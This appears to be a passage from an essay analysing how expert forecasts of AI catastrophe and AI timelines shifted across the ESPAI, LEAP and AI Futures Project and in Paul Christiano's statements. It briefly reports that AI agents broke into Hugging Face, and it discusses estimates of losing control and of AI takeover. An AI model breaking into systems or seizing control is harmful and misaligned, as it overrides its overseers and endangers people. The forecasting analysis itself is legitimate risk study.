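It is unclear whether they were right to move. Someone who expects a good speaker to make a strong case should allow for that beforehand, and raise her forecast only if the case is stronger than she expected. The 29 people all heard the same talk, and it may have been better than they expected. If each had heard a different talk and nearly all had raised their forecasts, that would suggest they had failed to allow for a strong case. The yardstick can't settle the matter either, because it can't assess moves that start from 50%. For any such move, the squared change equals the fall in p(1 − p). A move from 50% to 70%, for example, has a squared change of 0.04, and p(1 − p) falls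 from 0.25 to 0.21.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answer rose from 17% to 28%. The study combines these two options, so we can't tell how many people chose the higher one, which described their answer as a "firm, unchangeable view". It would be worrying if many did so after an hour's discussion of a question this uncertain.

### Four rounds of the ESPAI

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest record of opinion about AI risk. Over time, its respondents have forecast earlier dates and, most recently, a higher risk. Grace and colleagues report the dates for the first three rounds, and Portfolio gives the results of the fourth.

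| Round | 50% chance of machines doing every task by | Years from the survey | Median on the general extinction question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | Not asked |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 38 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 10% |

The forecast date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 18 years earlier over the next two rounds. The largest shift, between 2022 and 2023, followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so a real change of opinion among AI researchers is plausible. But the survey can't show how many individuals changed their minds, because AI Impacts draws up a new list of authors for each round.

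Changes in who responds matter most for the extinction question. Students who chose the field because of ChatGPT have started to publish, and they may have been more worried from the start. Their arrival could double the median even if no individual revised an estimate. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. If about half of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question in 2024 saw the general version, and their answers varied as much as in 2023, that rise is about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty.

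AI Impacts could remedy this fairly cheaply by inviting everyone who replied in one round to the next, whether or not they were still publishing, and reporting their answers separately. Even a few hundred repeat respondents would show how often researchers revise their estimates, and in which direction.

### The same panel a year later

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP keeps the same panelists from wave to wave, so it can track how their views change. In spring 2026, it repeated a question from the first wave, in summer 2025, about AI's overall effect on society. Among the same experts, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" had risen from 38% to 53%. Some experts had therefore changed their minds about how important AI will be, though the question did not cover how dangerous it will be.

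Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the LEAP panel for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of people within five years. This is nearly the same event as in the XPT, so the two sets of forecasts can be compared. Insider.gr reports the panel's overall medians in a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
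| AI experts, XPT, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, LEAP, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, XPT, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, LEAP, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' figure for 2100 is less than half of what it was, while the superforecasters' has hardly changed. The institute recruited a new panel for LEAP, so the fall may only mean that these experts were less worried to begin with, since four years of rapid progress probably didn't reassure anyone. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is ten times higher, although half of the period had already passed. But it rose only from 0.01% to 0.1%, and few people can tell those probabilities apart with any confidence.

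LEAP also asked experts to estimate the risk under a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Their medians by 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute describes this as a fivefold increase. Insider.gr says that assuming rapid progress roughly doubled the estimates, because it compares the rapid scenario with the overall forecast of 5% instead of the slow scenario.

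These conditional forecasts in effect commit panelists to update. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the typical expert should put the risk at about 10%, and a panelist who still says 5% ought to be able to explain why. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would reach 10% of the population. Some expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules first, which might explain an unchanged forecast.

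The panel also gave forecasts for a smaller disaster, an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters were more worried about this than the experts were, giving a median probability of 70% that it would happen by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. They seem to expect AI disasters but doubt that they will be enormous. Both groups' answers implied a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens before 2050, will come by 2031, soon enough for the institute to ask the same people again.

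The survey closed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so it doesn't show how the panel reacted to that or to anything later in 2026.

### AI Futures: from 2027 to 2029 and back

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publicly revises its forecasts every few months and gives reasons each time. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. The group forecasts when AI will gain new abilities, not the probability of extinction, but its members think that if those abilities arrived early, there would be too little time to make such systems safe.

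One of the group's several milestones is the automated coder, an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is the superhuman AI researcher, which is the equivalent for research staff and is harder to reach.

| Date | Forecast | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: all coding automated early in 2027 | – |
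| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: late 2029 | A new model, based on the length of coding tasks AI can complete |
| April 2026 | The same median: mid-2028 | New data, and a new view of what the milestone requires |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a superhuman researcher a 50% chance before 2029 | Mainly the model |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a superhuman researcher in 2027 | The view, after a report by METR |

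In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave four reasons for moving its automated coder forecast more than a year earlier, and said which came from new data and which from a change in the assumed requirements. The distinction matters because a forecaster who assumes weaker requirements can reach an earlier date without learning anything about the speed of AI. Some forecasts also change only because the forecaster thinks harder. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the update placed his own forecasts between those of Kokotajlo and Lifland, then thought about them more and wrote a correction. He admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection", and a survey taken before the correction would have recorded a different date.

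By August, the group was dissatisfied with its model because nobody knew how long a coding task an AI would have to manage before it could replace the engineers, or whether any length would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on revenue. Their dates changed little, but they felt somewhat more confident, so the update mostly made the forecast more resilient.

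Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts far more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They now expected a superhuman researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's own median had been about 2030, as quoted by Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

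A large revision is reasonable when an event that a forecaster gave a 4% chance seems to have happened, but the right size depends on how much the forecaster trusts the measurement. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Starting from 4%, the probability that it is real rises only to 27%, since 0.036 ÷ (0.036 + 0.096) = 0.27. If METR would make that mistake just 1% of the time, the probability rises to 79%. METR's own range, from 1.3 to 3, suggests considerable uncertainty. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) also describes the finding as being about improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, which is a narrower claim than that AI progress as a whole has doubled.

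In addition to METR's estimate, the authors used simple extrapolations, for example of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also went back to their own model, kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. This meant discarding at least 96% of the runs, so the result depends on scenarios they had considered least likely. They acknowledged that the model had been wrong, listed possible causes without reaching a firm conclusion, and warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

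The November claim that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027* also needs careful reading. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Both claims can be true because the November one is about something else, how much AI is speeding up AI research. A reader who saw only the headlines would think that the world had gone from well behind the scenario to well ahead of it in nine months.

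Zvi, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the revision went in the right direction but should have come sooner. The companies had been describing their internal pace for months, and he thought a lot of people were now "fixing their failure to update previously". If he is right, the forecasters had underreacted to strong evidence until an outside body confirmed it. But waiting for confirmation is not obviously a mistake when the companies have a financial interest in appearing to move fast. He also worried that some people were now going too far, and put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

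The group's forecast moved from 2027 to late 2029 and then back to 2027. A small change in an assumed growth rate can move a date a long way when it adds up over several years, and the group had always said it would revise in both directions, so these changes don't show that it reasoned badly. They do suggest that any single date from the group needs a margin of at least two years.

### Christiano's "now"

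Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later for the US government, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. The next day, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control, introducing the warning with the words "I now believe". The word "now" shows that his view had changed. He attributed the change to the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment, and said that incidents involving AI agents had made the risks more than theoretical.

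The size of the change in Paul Christiano's forecast can't be measured, because "meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 30%. His timing was also vague, though deliberately so. Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* reports that his forecast for fully automated AI research ranged from several months to several years.

Christiano was more specific in three lectures that November. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue. The text of the lectures is in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

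His 50% estimate applies only if the world does nothing to slow down, and he hoped the real figure was much lower, so comparing it with the "meaningful risk" he described two months earlier doesn't show that his estimate shot up. By takeover, he means that AI systems have the kind of power over events that people have today. He thinks many people would probably die, but some or all could survive. In a podcast that month, he also gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year, whether or not it attacked, again assuming no slowdown (Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). His September statement therefore records a change in his view, while his later numbers differ at least partly because the conditions and the event differ. Checking whether his view moves again would require asking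 him the same question later, with the same conditions.
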